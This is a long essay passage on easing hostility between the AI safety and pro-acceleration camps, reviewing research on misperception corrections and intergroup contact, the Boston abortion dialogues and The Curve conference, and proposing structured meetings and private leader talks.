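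Before publishing, the team can test whether the results help by showing them to a random half of the respondents. Each person in that half would see their own guess beside the true figure, as the legislators did. Two weeks later, all respondents would rate the other camp again and receive an invitation to a real meeting with its members. With 300 people who had already rated the other camp once, the team could reliably detect a change in warmth of about 5 points, under the assumptions of the workshop example. A correction is unlikely to change warmth by much more than that, so a null result would be hard to interpret, but whether people accept the invitation matters more than how they rate the other camp.

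### When a correction won't help

**The hostile belief may be accurate.** Lees and Cikara ran a version of their experiment about men and women, using disputes such as whether to open a single-sex school choir to everyone. Women overestimated how much men would object, but men's guesses about women were not significantly wrong, mainly because women did object more. A survey might likewise show that most safety advocates want development to stop, or that most accelerationists would accept no rules at all. Publishing this could increase hostility for a while, but hiding it would damage trust in later surveys. Respondents may also understate their views. Lees and Cikara suggested that some men may have understated their annoyance, and an accelerationist who knows that his answers will appear in a report on civility may do the same.

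**The leaders really are extreme.** *Misperceptions About Out-Partisans' Democratic Values May Erode Democracy* (Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people infer what ordinary opponents value from what leaders and a visible few do. This misjudges ordinary members, but it may still predict what will happen. A safety advocate who learns that a third of accelerationists support testing can answer that this third doesn't run the political groups or write the White House's posts. Nobody elects the leaders of the AI camps, so they depend less on their members than party leaders do on their voters. The figures might be more useful inside the accelerationist camp, where they would show supporters of testing how many others agree with them.

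**People distrust the sponsor.** Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, gave some people a correction, then either cast doubt on the survey behind it or contradicted its result. In both cases, the correction no longer had any effect. Druckman argued in an earlier working paper that such competing information is normal in a democracy, and it is certainly normal on X. One participant in a study by Braley and colleagues complained to the university's ethics board that the researchers were spreading Republican propaganda, because they had shown that ordinary Republicans were more committed to democracy than Democrats tend to think.

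An AI survey would quickly attract the same complaint. Accelerationists would dismiss one funded by Coefficient Giving, and safety advocates would dismiss one funded by Andreessen Horowitz. Splitting the cost between funders from both camps would help, as would releasing the questionnaire and as much of the data as anonymity allows. The people who vouched for the wording should then present the results to their own side. An accelerationist investor who tells other investors they have misjudged the safety camp is harder to dismiss than a safety advocate who says the same.

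## Bring ordinary members together

A safety advocate might read in a survey that a third of accelerationists support testing, but having dinner with one of them would probably be more convincing. Such a dinner relies on the contact hypothesis, the idea that dealing with members of another group, under the right conditions, makes people less prejudiced against the whole group. The psychologist Gordon Allport set it out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), after earlier studies had suggested that desegregated housing and workplaces made white Americans less prejudiced against Black people.

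Allport didn't think that just any contact would help. If it stayed casual, he warned, "the more contact the more trouble". He named four conditions that should make it work:

- the two groups have equal status during the contact, whatever their status outside it;
- they share a goal;
- they cooperate to reach it;
- authorities, laws or customs support the contact.

Casual contact between the AI camps is already common, and many of their members have worked together, but hostility rose anyway. Equal status is fairly easy to arrange between two groups of experts. Support from authority is harder to get now that the White House is campaigning against effective altruists, though employers and well-known investors could provide some.

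### How much contact helps

For years, the evidence that contact reduces prejudice looked overwhelming. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, pooled 515 studies with about 250,000 participants and found that people who had more contact with a group were typically less prejudiced against it, even where Allport's conditions were missing. They saw little need to demonstrate the general effect again.

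Only 5% of those studies were experiments, though. Most were surveys, and people who are already less prejudiced are more likely to seek out members of other groups. Pettigrew and Tropp checked for this and judged that it didn't explain their result. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, kept only the 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day after the contact began.

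The average effect hardly changed, so the lack of random assignment can't have been the main problem. Paluck and her co-authors were worried because larger experiments found smaller effects, which often happens when researchers leave small, disappointing experiments unpublished. In three of the experiments, researchers wrote an analysis plan in advance, which stops them from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. The average effect in those three was 0.016 standard deviations, compared with 0.451 for the rest. Three experiments are very few, and they dealt with difficult cases, such as Christians and Muslims in Nigeria. But the overall average also depended heavily on studies of contact with disabled people, and fell to 0.20 without them.

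Later reviews included many more registered experiments, whose plans the researchers had posted beforehand. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) covered 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries, and counted only the outcomes that researchers had named in advance as their main ones. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) pooled 61 papers on in-person meetings, some registered and some not. The table converts each average into points of warmth, assuming the same standard deviation as in the workshop example (25 points).

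| Review | What it pooled | Average effect, in standard deviations | Equivalent in points of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | 11 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 experiments | 0.39 | 10 |
| Clochard | 61 papers, all experiments | 0.29 | 7 |
| Clochard, registered experiments only | A subset of the 61 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Lowe | 41 registered experiments | 0.08 | 2 |

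The remaining dispute is over whether the effect is small or very small. In camps this small, a 2-point gain is about as hard to detect as what remains of a one-off treatment's effect, so anyone who judges a meeting by its effect on average warmth will probably learn nothing.

Lowe also found that contact changes how people treat the individuals they met more than how they see the whole group, though Clochard found that it improved both. The limit Lowe found is severe for a government trying to reconcile millions of citizens, but it matters less in a quarrel between a few thousand people. Ten gatherings of 24 people, half from each camp, would introduce 1,440 pairs of opponents, and many of those pairs would meet again through work.

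The reviews offer little evidence about which kind of contact works best. In Lowe's collection, in-person meetings that satisfied all four of Allport's conditions worked no better than the rest. Clochard had outsiders rate the experiments, and they judged that none fully met any of the conditions. The experiments with the clearest common goals had smaller effects, but Clochard suspects that researchers who gave participants no common goal may have written up their results only when the effect was large. Experiments that deliberately vary the kind of contact provide better evidence.

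### Teammates and opponents

For *Types of Contact* (2021), Lowe organised cricket leagues for men of different castes in India. He put some men in single-caste teams and others in mixed teams, chose their opponents at random, and kept a comparison group out of the leagues. Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines, favoured their own caste less and traded more efficiently. Playing against men from other castes generally had the opposite effect and reduced dealings between castes.

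Most public meetings between the AI camps put people on opposing teams. In a staged debate, or a hearing with one witness from each side, one person does well when the other does badly. Debates may help the audience, but Lowe's result suggests they could leave the debaters less willing to deal with each other.

*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) tested mixed teams in a much harsher setting. The Islamic State (ISIS) had driven about 100,000 Christians from their homes in northern Iraq in 2014, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams for two-month leagues and randomly assigned each team three extra players, who were either all Muslims or all fellow Christians. The Muslim players had also fled ISIS.

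Christians with Muslim teammates behaved quite differently towards the people they had met through the league. Compared with players on all-Christian teams, they were:

- 13 percentage points more likely to say they wouldn't mind joining a mixed team next season;
- 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize;
- 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later.

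Outside the league, Mousa could detect little change. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car, and invited them all to a mixed dinner with their families. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or attend the dinner. They were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslim civilians as much as other players did. They did agree more strongly that ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, but agreeing with a statement takes less effort than changing behaviour. Players on mixed teams that reached the final also behaved better towards Muslim strangers. Mousa hadn't planned that comparison, so it is only a hint that success helps.

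A safety researcher and a startup engineer might similarly work well together and stay in touch, yet both keep posting about "doomers" and reckless accelerationists in general. That would still be progress, because each could check a rumour with someone in the other camp before repeating it.

Keeping groups apart may also make people discriminate more. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren gave low-income Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria 16 weeks of computer classes, some mixed and some with only one religion. The mixed classes didn't reduce prejudice. Men in them discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but Paluck and her co-authors explain that this was because the single-religion classes had made men discriminate more than those who took no class. Both AI camps hold many of their own retreats and conferences. If something similar happens there, reserving a fifth of the places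 at an existing event for the other camp might do as much good as holding a special event to bridge the divide.

### What to talk about

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democratic and Republican strangers for video calls of about 12 minutes. In their first experiment, 478 people described their perfect day to a supporter of the other party, but the researchers told only 260 of them about their partner's politics. Those 260 were 9 degrees warmer towards the other party's voters than the rest after the call, and were more likely to think that those voters respected their own side. Both differences had vanished three months later. Even straight after the call, none of nine other outcomes, such as support for bipartisan lawmaking or refusal to vote for candidates who break democratic norms,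 had reliably improved.

People in the comparison group also had a pleasant chat with an opponent, but they didn't know the other person was one. That knowledge made the difference, so a mixer where nobody mentions their views on AI would probably do little to improve how the camps see each other.

In a second experiment, with 338 people, Santoro and Broockman varied the topic. Talking about a perfect day again made people warmer toward the other party. Asking people to explain what they liked about their own party didn't make them significantly warmer, and left them feeling less listened to. Asking what they disliked about the other party didn't make them significantly warmer either, but it had unexpected benefits. These conversations lasted about 18 minutes, compared with about 14 for the perfect-day ones, and people came away more convinced that talking across party lines matters. In the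 recordings, many participants agreed with their partner's criticisms of their own party. Perhaps hearing opponents concede their side's faults is more reassuring than hearing them praise its virtues.

Talking with members of the other party can reduce hostility even when the subject is politics. For *We Need to Talk* (2021), Matthew Levendusky and Dominik Stecula brought 553 people to 28 sessions around Philadelphia. Participants read an article and discussed it for about 15 minutes in groups of four to six. Some groups with members of both parties read that the parties agree on many policies, while others read about the best beach towns in New Jersey. Those who had discussed politics liked and trusted the other party more. They still felt warmer a week later, although their gains in trust had waned and only 35% of participants answered the second survey. A third set of groups, each drawn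 from a single party, read that the divide was widening, and their feelings toward the other party didn't change. According to the Polarization Research Lab's review of *We Need to Talk*, the researchers changed the article and the mix of people together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

The review also reports that the mixed political discussions had almost no effect on strong partisans. This is discouraging for the AI camps, because most people who care enough to attend such discussions will hold strong views. However, the experiment was short, and its strong partisans had probably never had to work with each other.

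The common element in these conversations and those with the agreeable chatbot opponent in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* seems to be discussing unexpected agreement. AI safety advocates and accelerationists could discuss their shared concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, or their shared hope of curing diseases.

The effect of a conversation may last longer than Santoro and Broockman's result suggests. CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, describes an experiment in which participants still felt less dislike three months after talking with a supporter of the other side. Participants had expected to feel uncomfortable, but they enjoyed these talks as much as talks with people on their own side.

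Braver Angels, a nonprofit that runs workshops for conservatives and liberals, has the conversation programme with the longest follow-up. It borrowed its method from couples therapy, where a therapist tries to stop partners from putting all the blame on one person and to interrupt their most destructive fights. Participants reflect on their own side as well as the other. According to Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute, they explain the experiences and motives behind their beliefs, without trying to persuade anyone or reach a compromise.

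Brown University's *Couples Therapy for a Divided America* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned students at four universities either to attend a workshop or only to fill in three rounds of surveys. A week after the workshops, the students who attended expressed 22% less hostility towards the other party. They also showed less bias on an implicit association test, which is harder to fake because it infers attitudes from response speed. Brown University's *Political ‘couples therapy’ could heal a divided America, study finds* (2021) gives the results after six months, a period that included the start of the pandemic and much of the 2020 election campaign. Some effects had worn off and the difference in implicit bias was statistically weaker, but the workshop students were still more willing than the comparison group to donate money to programmes like this one.

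That is the most encouraging result for a meeting that deals directly with disagreement. But the comparison group didn't meet anyone, so we can't tell from this trial whether a structured workshop works better than casual conversation over pizza.

### When friendliness helps the stronger side

Some psychologists think that friendly meetings between unequal groups can weaken the disadvantaged group's support for change. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) gave one group of participants power over another, then had the two groups discuss either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the weaker group who had discussed common ground expected fairer treatment than those who had discussed differences, but the powerful group didn't meet those expectations when it divided up resources. In a second study, Arab citizens of Israel who had more friendly contact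 with Jews also saw Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer were less supportive of efforts to change the inequality between the two groups. Because this study was a survey, it can't establish that the contact lowered that support.

*Let Them Eat Harmony* argues more broadly that people in a disadvantaged group who come to like the advantaged group may underestimate the injustice they face and become less motivated to challenge it.

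Each camp can see itself as the weaker one. The White House opposes safety advocates, and they don't control the companies that decide what to build. Accelerationists can point to public fear of AI and to their critics' larger midterm spending. The objection therefore means something different to each camp.

- **For the safety camp**, the danger is that an advocate who becomes friends with engineers at an AI company stops pressing for outside evaluators, because the engineers are obviously decent people. They may well be. They also don't decide when the company releases a model.
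- **For the pro-acceleration camp**, the danger is that a startup founder who likes the safety researchers he has met stops objecting to a testing rule that only large companies can afford to follow. The people drafting the rule may never have been at the dinner.

People outside both camps, such as AI ethics researchers, could lose too. The two camps, both well funded, might become friendly and agree to drop the subject of biased hiring software.

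The parallel with Israel is loose, because nobody is born into an AI camp and both camps have money and lawyers. In Santoro and Broockman's first experiment, a 12-minute call also didn't change people's policy views. The risk looks more serious for junior people in a long, friendly programme that one company hosts and pays for, especially if they hope to work for that company.

Organisers should still bring the two camps together despite this risk, but they can make sure that differences of interest come up. In Saguy's experiment, the groups that discussed their differences didn't develop such optimistic expectations. Organisers should also tell guests that nobody expects them to soften their public positions. Before and after the programme, organisers can ask everyone how strongly they support their own camp's main demands. If support falls in only one camp, and nobody has offered that camp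 new evidence or a concession, the meetings may be making its members complacent.

### Planning the meetings

The people who accept an invitation are usually the easiest to reach. Santoro and Broockman screened 7,756 people for their first experiment, and 478 ended up in conversations, partly because of scheduling and software problems. In The Fulcrum, Levendusky and Stecula wrote that most people don't want to talk to the other side because they expect it to be a waste of time. Busy engineers will think so too, so an invitation that promises useful work with good people is likely to attract more of them than one that promises dialogue.

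Guests should be typical of their camp, and might include model evaluators, startup engineers, open-source developers and policy staff. An accelerationist who likes a safety researcher with private doubts about the risk may think no better of her colleagues. Lowe suggests that researchers test whether contact does more to improve attitudes toward a whole group when people seem typical of their group and everyone is aware of group membership. Guests could therefore introduce themselves with a sentence about their own position on AI, which would also spare them the label "doomer" or "decel".

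Pairing people of similar seniority helps keep their status equal, since a graduate student is unlikely to argue freely with a chief scientist who might hire her. One host from each camp should sign the invitation and share the cost. In Clochard's review, stronger support from authorities was associated with larger effects, so a public endorsement from someone each camp respects is worth seeking. Famous figures should not attend, because they would turn the evening into a performance. They need separate private meetings.

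Guests should avoid AI policy for the first half hour. They could talk in pairs about their perfect day or how they came to work on AI. After that, each person could name the weakest argument that people on their own side make. This borrows from the conversations in which partisans conceded each other's criticisms, although nobody in those experiments had to criticise their own side first. Then the group can turn to what divides them. None of these experiments tested whether a pleasant start makes it easier to discuss disagreements, but it is an easy precaution.

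The next step is a shared task. Lowe, in an article from the American Economic Association, advises giving people goals "where they can succeed and fail together". Mixed teams of four could spend a day using AI models to find and fix security flaws in open-source software that hospitals rely on. This would let accelerationists show what AI is good for while safety advocates reduce a danger they worry about. Any contest should be between mixed teams, never between the two camps. The task should be one that most teams can finish in the time available, given what Mousa found about teams that did well.

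One evening is probably too little. The median experiment in Lowe's review involved an hour of contact, and the average effect across experiments was tiny. Mousa's footballers played together for two months and were still mixing six months later, partly because many carried on training. A reasonable programme might start with a full day for the task, followed by an evening every fortnight for two months, so that people meet again before the goodwill fades. A small grant could then help any team that wants to continue, as a football pitch did in Iraq.

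Organisers also have to decide whether guests should meet many people or spend more time with a few. VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* describes a field experiment in India in which meeting many members of another group corrected people's mistaken beliefs about it, while repeated meetings with one person built social and economic ties. Neither completely changed people's views of the whole group. Guests could do some of both by meeting as many people as possible on the first day and then staying in the same team.

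People in different cities, such as Washington and San Francisco, can meet by video. In Lowe's review, online contact had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than contact in person. This suggests that organisers needn't cancel a meeting because the guests live far apart. It doesn't prove that meeting online is better, because only seven of the 41 experiments took place online and they differed from the rest in other ways.

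To find out whether any of this works, organisers can invite more people than they have places for and hold a lottery. Six months later, they could ask winners and losers whether they have worked with someone from the other camp, and check everyone's public posts for accusations made without evidence. If 20% of the losers and 45% of the winners had worked with someone from the other camp, about 50 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The groups would need to be somewhat larger if whole teams enter the lottery together, because teammates influence one another. The check on public posts is the harder test because it shows whether people have become fairer to members of the other camp whom they have never met, which is where Mousa's footballers changed least.

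## Bring leaders together in private

Most people in either AI camp will never spend a day fixing software with someone from the other. They know the other camp mainly through its loudest members and what their own leaders say about it. Those leaders include heads of advocacy groups, investors with large followings, podcast hosts and directors of political funds. One hostile post from a leader can undo much of the goodwill built over friendly dinners. But leaders can also change what a whole organisation does by pulling an advert or telling staff to stop using a word.

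Leaders have more to lose than ordinary members do. In PBS's *Public Enemies, Private Friends*, a documentary about secret talks between abortion activists in Boston, Melissa Kogut, who ran an abortion-rights group, says that movements have to put the stakes in the starkest terms because shades of grey confuse people. Nicki Nichols Gamble, then head of Planned Parenthood in Massachusetts, adds that a leader's job is to represent a point of view, and that leaders who do it badly lose the job. A leader who is friendly to an opponent in public therefore risks losing the trust of a board, donors and followers. In private, the same leader can be curious without that risk.

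### The Boston abortion talks

On 30 December 1994, John Salvi shot and killed Shannon Lowney, a receptionist at a Planned Parenthood clinic in Brookline, next to Boston, and wounded three other people there. He then drove two miles to a second clinic, where he killed another receptionist, Lee Ann Nichols, and wounded two more people. The state's governor and Boston's Catholic cardinal, Bernard Law, called for talks between supporters and opponents of abortion rights.

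A local nonprofit, the Public Conversations Project, knew how to arrange them. Its founder, Laura Chasin, a former family therapist, had watched a televised discussion of abortion turn into a screaming match, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tough talk turns to trust*. From 1990 she ran dialogues among less prominent people. *Us and Them* describes her rules, which banned name-calling and accusations phrased as questions. After the shootings, she and her colleagues consulted many community leaders, and in July 1995 they invited six women.

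Gamble, Kogut and the Reverend Anne Fowler, an Episcopal priest, called themselves pro-choice. The other three called themselves pro-life: Frances Hogan, a lawyer who led Women Affirming Life; Madeline McComish, a chemist who led Massachusetts Citizens for Life; and Barbara Thorp, who directed the archdiocese's Pro-Life Office. These six gave the speeches and lobbied the legislators.

The invitation asked for only four meetings. The women would attend as individuals and would not look for common ground or a compromise. *Talking with the Enemy* (Fowler, Gamble and colleagues, 2001), an article all six later wrote together, lists the goals as communicating openly away from the media, building mutual respect, calming the rhetoric and reducing the risk of more shootings.

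They were still nervous. Hogan feared a scandal if people thought she was treating abortion as something reasonable people could disagree about. Kogut, who was new in her job, wondered how to justify the time to her board. The second facilitator, the mediator Susan Podziba, refused to be the group's spokesperson because she had a five-year-old daughter and feared an attack. They met in a windowless basement and didn't tell their organisations.

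At the first meeting, on 5 September 1995, they couldn't agree on what to call each other. Five of the six were willing to use "prolife" and "prochoice". Gamble refused because she considered her own cause pro-life too, and this still angered Thorp years later. They also couldn't agree on "unborn baby" or "fetus", so they settled uneasily on "human fetus".

The women sat in a circle, each next to someone from the other side, and had equal time to speak. Their ground rules were:

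- use terms that everyone can at least tolerate;
- don't interrupt, grandstand or make personal attacks;
- speak for yourself and not for your organisation;
- don't argue for your cause;
- keep everything confidential unless all six agree on a way to go public.

Some of them found the rule against arguing agonising, and Hogan never stopped hoping that the other women would change their minds. But the group credited the rule with keeping the talks going, because they could speak candidly when they expected to be challenged but not attacked.

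The facilitators also asked the women for their "hot buttons", the words that made it hard for them to keep listening. Podziba recalls filling flip charts with 100 or 200 of them, including "murderer" and "feminazi", and then asking the women to discuss abortion without using any. The women practised repeating back what an opponent had said, and often got it wrong. In one session, each woman explained why she had given so much of her life to the issue.

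### What changed in Boston and what didn't

The six women continued their talks after the fourth meeting, and by January 2001 they had met for more than 150 hours. On the first anniversary of the shootings, Fowler and Gamble officiated at a memorial service for the two receptionists, and Hogan and Thorp attended. Gamble thanked people for their prayers, including those who disagreed with her. Podziba remembers Gamble saying afterwards that she could have used the occasion to raise money by claiming to be under attack.

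Their public language changed too. Hogan told National Public Radio that she believed abortion was killing but did not call it murder. McComish refused to release a colleague's reply to an article by Gamble because it answered something Gamble hadn't said. Kogut turned down invitations from broadcasters to pick a fight with her opponents.

The talks also led to practical warnings. In February 1996 Donald Spitz, a Virginia minister who had praised Salvi's "righteous deed", announced a visit to Boston. McComish, Hogan and Thorp wrote to tell him he wasn't welcome. He and several allies suggested that McComish was betraying the cause, but he stayed away. The pro-life women also alerted Gamble when they thought she might be in physical danger.

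All six women became firmer in their views on abortion and concluded that their differences came from irreconcilable worldviews. They couldn't agree on a joint charity project, such as feeding the poor.

Hogan found that the calmer language helped her own side, because it reached people who had never listened before. Leaders in the AI camps may find this the most persuasive part of the story, since it gives them a self-interested reason for civility that they can give their boards.

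The group found it harder to go public than to talk. They abandoned their first attempt when McComish said that she couldn't put her organisation at risk. The joint article then took about two years, and the women fought over it line by line. They got stuck on the Declaration of Independence, which both sides claimed as support, and eventually each side described its beliefs in a separate statement. The *Boston Globe*'s style rules banned the word "prolife", and the paper made an exception only after the group threatened to take the article to a rival. The article appeared on 28 January 2001, and most reactions were warm. But a priest told one of the women that she had done something evil, and friends of Gamble's called the talks the stupidest use of time they had heard of.

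Almost everything known about these talks comes from the participants, who were proud of them. The best outside evidence is a *Globe* article from around the first anniversary of the killings. Its reporter, who didn't know about the talks, asked whether activists had lowered their voices and answered with "a qualified yes". The talks may not explain the change, because the killings had also shocked people into speaking more carefully.

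The evidence that the talks prevented violence is weaker still. National Catholic Reporter's *Reducing angry rhetoric helped abortion dialogue* suggests that calmer language may have helped end a period in which leaders on both sides received death threats. That is possible, but a man who shoots strangers may not listen to the leaders of any movement. In 1998 James Kopp murdered Barnett Slepian, a doctor who performed abortions, near Buffalo, New York, where the six women in the talks had little influence.

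Some of this would apply to AI better than the rest. Many AI leaders already know each other, so they are less likely to see each other as monsters. But they have far more money at stake than Boston's activists did, and mutual respect doesn't remove an investor's interest in a bill. Boston's activists also spoke mainly to one state through a few newspapers and stations, whereas an AI leader who softens will quickly hear from angry followers on X.

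### The Curve

The AI world's closest equivalent is The Curve, a conference held each year since 2024 in Berkeley, California. It brings together people from AI companies, government, think tanks, unions, the press and both camps. The first one drew 220 people, according to Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025). The institute, a think tank partly inspired by the conference, now runs it. About 350 people came in 2025, and a few hundred in October 2026.

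At *The Curve*, a weekend event run by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, the organisers choose the guests and plan the weekend around conversation. They encourage people to skip sessions if they would rather talk, and the venue has nooks for small groups and stays open late. Some sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may report what they heard but not who said it. Journalists can apply to attend and normally wear a badge.

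People with very different views came away pleased. In Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Reflections on The Curve*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the groups had a lot to learn from each other and that the barriers to dialogue were low. Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, noticed that "doomers" and "bloomers" often start from the same facts and that both want transparency, doomers to catch danger early and bloomers so that people will trust and adopt AI. A volunteer who helped run the event argued in *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025) that carefully selecting guests let people from opposing camps lower their guard, and guessed that this was its most important effect.

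These are testimonials, some of which the organisers requested, and nobody appears to have measured attitudes before and after. Mowshowitz, who writes from the safety side, gave a less tidy account in *Bending the Curve*. He recalls that the first year's billing was "doomers vs. accelerationists", but says the two groups mostly got along by 2025. He hardly ever heard anyone call someone else evil, and never heard it said of "anyone who actually showed up". Similarly, the goodwill of the footballers Mousa studied mostly stopped at the people they had met.

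Politeness also kept guests from discussing some disagreements. One guest, who posts as Deepfates, told people about working for a rogue AI to spread autonomous agents, and they responded with polite confusion. Mowshowitz observed that strong disagreements were present but that people didn't discuss them.

The guest list also narrows the range of opinion, because the organisers look for people who expect AI to be transformative. At the 2025 event, guests pinned their forecasts to a scale on which 8 meant AI would be as important as electricity or the internet, and 10 meant it would be comparable to the rise of the human species. Only one of the dozens of pins was at 8, and the person who set up the board had put it there as an example.

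Not everyone came ready to hear the other side, either. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, debated the journalist Timothy Lee about whether AI agents will be hard to control. Mowshowitz missed the debate but had expected it to be funny and one-sided, presumably in Shlegeris's favour. The writer Eli Pariser thought Lee had raised compelling objections to the safety argument, as he wrote in *What I Saw Around The Curve*.

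### What happened outside

In *A Coalition For The Future*, Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, describes hearing a lot of private talk at the 2025 conference about a bargain on federal preemption and meeting few people there who would have refused it. But each side doubted that it could trust the other in a deal, and many guests had fought each other over the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

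Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute's call to ban superintelligence had confirmed many accelerationists' worst suspicions, and a wave of angry posts about Anthropic had done the same for the safety camp. In one encouraging exchange, Sriram Krishnan, then an AI adviser at the White House, wrote a thoughtful post about his disagreements with the safety movement, and many safety advocates replied just as thoughtfully. He asked for more conversations between people who expect very fast progress and those who are more sceptical, which a three-hour session at The Curve had offered.

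Leicht hoped that by the next conference people would look back on a year of détente, but the year brought physical attacks and White House memes. The quarrel might have been worse without The Curve, but a weekend of goodwill among a few hundred people clearly can't hold back a president's campaign against one of the camps. Beyond Intractability's *Contradictory Thoughts About Dialogue* gives a reason to expect this, which is that people who go through a dialogue find it hard to change the attitudes of friends and co-workers who weren't there. Beyond Intractability's conflict specialists also admired the Boston talks, whose participants led organisations and kept meeting for years.

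In October 2026 the mood was darker. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) found people chatty and warm, with dread "bordering on panic" underneath. Several speakers proposed limiting how intelligent AI systems may become, according to *Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Platformer couldn't name the speakers because they spoke under the Chatham House Rule.

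That report shows a weakness of the rule. Readers learned that influential people had apparently agreed in private on something drastic, but couldn't learn who they were or whether any accelerationist had objected. Two weeks earlier, Sacks had suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Someone who already believes that will see an anonymous agreement in Berkeley as more proof.

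### Were accelerationists there?

Some were, but not many among the named speakers. The organisers' page for 2026 listed nearly 90 people, with more to come. Those closest to the pro-acceleration camp were:

- Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz;
- Neil Chilson, who holds the same post at the Abundance Institute, a pro-innovation think tank;
- the economist Tyler Cowen, a long-standing advocate of faster growth;
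- Hammond, who is nearer the middle.

A separate page from the Golden Gate Institute for AI also lists Krishnan, who had left the White House by then. By contrast, at least a dozen speakers do safety research, fund it or campaign for it, including the scientist Yoshua Bengio, the head of Coefficient Giving and a Future of Life Institute staff member.

Perault's presence matters because his employer is one of the main funders of Leading the Future, and Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* names nobody from the firm among the guests in 2024 and 2025. But the list has no founder of e/acc, no serving White House official, and none of Andreessen, Tan or Sacks. It also has nobody else from the circle around the *All-In* podcast, whose influence on Trump's AI agenda is the subject of *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). Joe Allen, an ally of Steve Bannon, represented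 the populist right, but he is hostile to AI. The conference was a good place to meet accelerationists who already enjoy talking to the safety camp, but most of the people who write the harshest posts were not there.

A smaller event gave each camp one speaker. In November 2025, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, held a public discussion called the "AI Triad". The speakers were Jason Crawford, whose institute promotes a culture of progress; Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; and Amba Kak of AI Now, which studies concentrated power in the AI industry. Including Kak was a good idea, since people worried about present harms have reason to dislike a private pact between the other two camps. But the event lasted an hour and had an audience, so the speakers had little chance to admit doubts about their own side.

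### How to run private talks between AI leaders

A conference like The Curve is a good place to find people for talks that follow the Boston model. It can't replace those talks, because they require the same few opponents to meet repeatedly.

**The convenor** should be a professional mediator with no position on AI, working with a second facilitator. Funders from both camps should split the cost. The Golden Gate Institute could make introductions, but accelerationists might distrust it as host because of its speaker list. Much of the work comes before anyone meets. Chasin's staff often had to assure people that a dialogue wasn't a hidden attempt to change their minds. The facilitators could interview 20 people in each camp and ask which opponents they respect enough to meet.

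**The invitations** should go to three people from each camp: the head of an advocacy group, the director of a political fund, and a writer or podcaster. One of the safety advocates should want AI development to stop, or others who hold that view will disown the talks. One of the accelerationists should come from e/acc. Chief executives of rival AI companies should stay away. Competitors who privately agree on how fast to build may break antitrust law, which is why Platformer discussed an explicit waiver for safety work. The invitation should ask for four meetings, as in Boston, since busy people can agree to that without committing to a longer process.

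**Confidentiality** has to be stricter than the Chatham House Rule, because in a group of six, anyone who knows the guest list can guess who said what. The Boston rule, that nothing leaves the room unless everyone agrees, works better. It is harder to decide whether to hide the existence of the talks. The Boston women did, because they feared for their lives, and this spring's attacks give AI leaders some reason to do the same. But people in this quarrel already accuse each other of secret coordination, and a leak would make innocent meetings look like a plot. As a compromise, each participant could tell one trusted person in their organisation. At the first meeting, the group should also write a short statement saying who is taking part, who is paying and that nobody is negotiating. They can release it after a year, or at once if the talks leak.

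**The rules on language** can start from the insults that the camps already use. The participants should draw up their own list, but it might look like this:

| Hot button | Who it offends | What to say instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Doomer", "cult" | Safety camp | "People who think catastrophe is likely" |
| "Hoax", "psyop" | Safety camp | "A danger I think you overstate" |
| "Reckless", "gambling with our lives" | Accelerationists | "A risk I think is too high to take" |
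| "You're happy to let patients die" | Safety camp | "A delay I think would cost lives" |
| "Bought" | Both | "Would your funder accept the opposite conclusion?" |

The last replacement is still uncomfortable, and it should be. Leaders who can't ask about money will leave with their main suspicion intact.

The leaders should first discuss these words, then how each of them came to work on AI. Next, each could name something the other camp says about them that isn't true. The Boston ban on arguing for one's cause makes sense for these early meetings, but it should end after them. The Boston women disagreed about when a human life begins to matter, whereas the podcast guests that Koçak and colleagues studied disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, which evidence can change. Leaders who never discuss whether AI is dangerous will also reasonably wonder why they came. But they should leave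 bargaining over bills to a separate, publicly announced negotiation, or critics could fairly accuse them of collusion.

Before attacking an opponent's argument in print, a participant could send that person the sentences that describe it and allow a day for corrections. This would do for both camps what McComish did inside her own organisation. If the group later writes a joint article, each camp should state its view in its own words, every participant should have a veto, and the article shouldn't include policy recommendations. Two years is too long to wait in this field, so a single page after six months might be a better target than a Boston-style essay.

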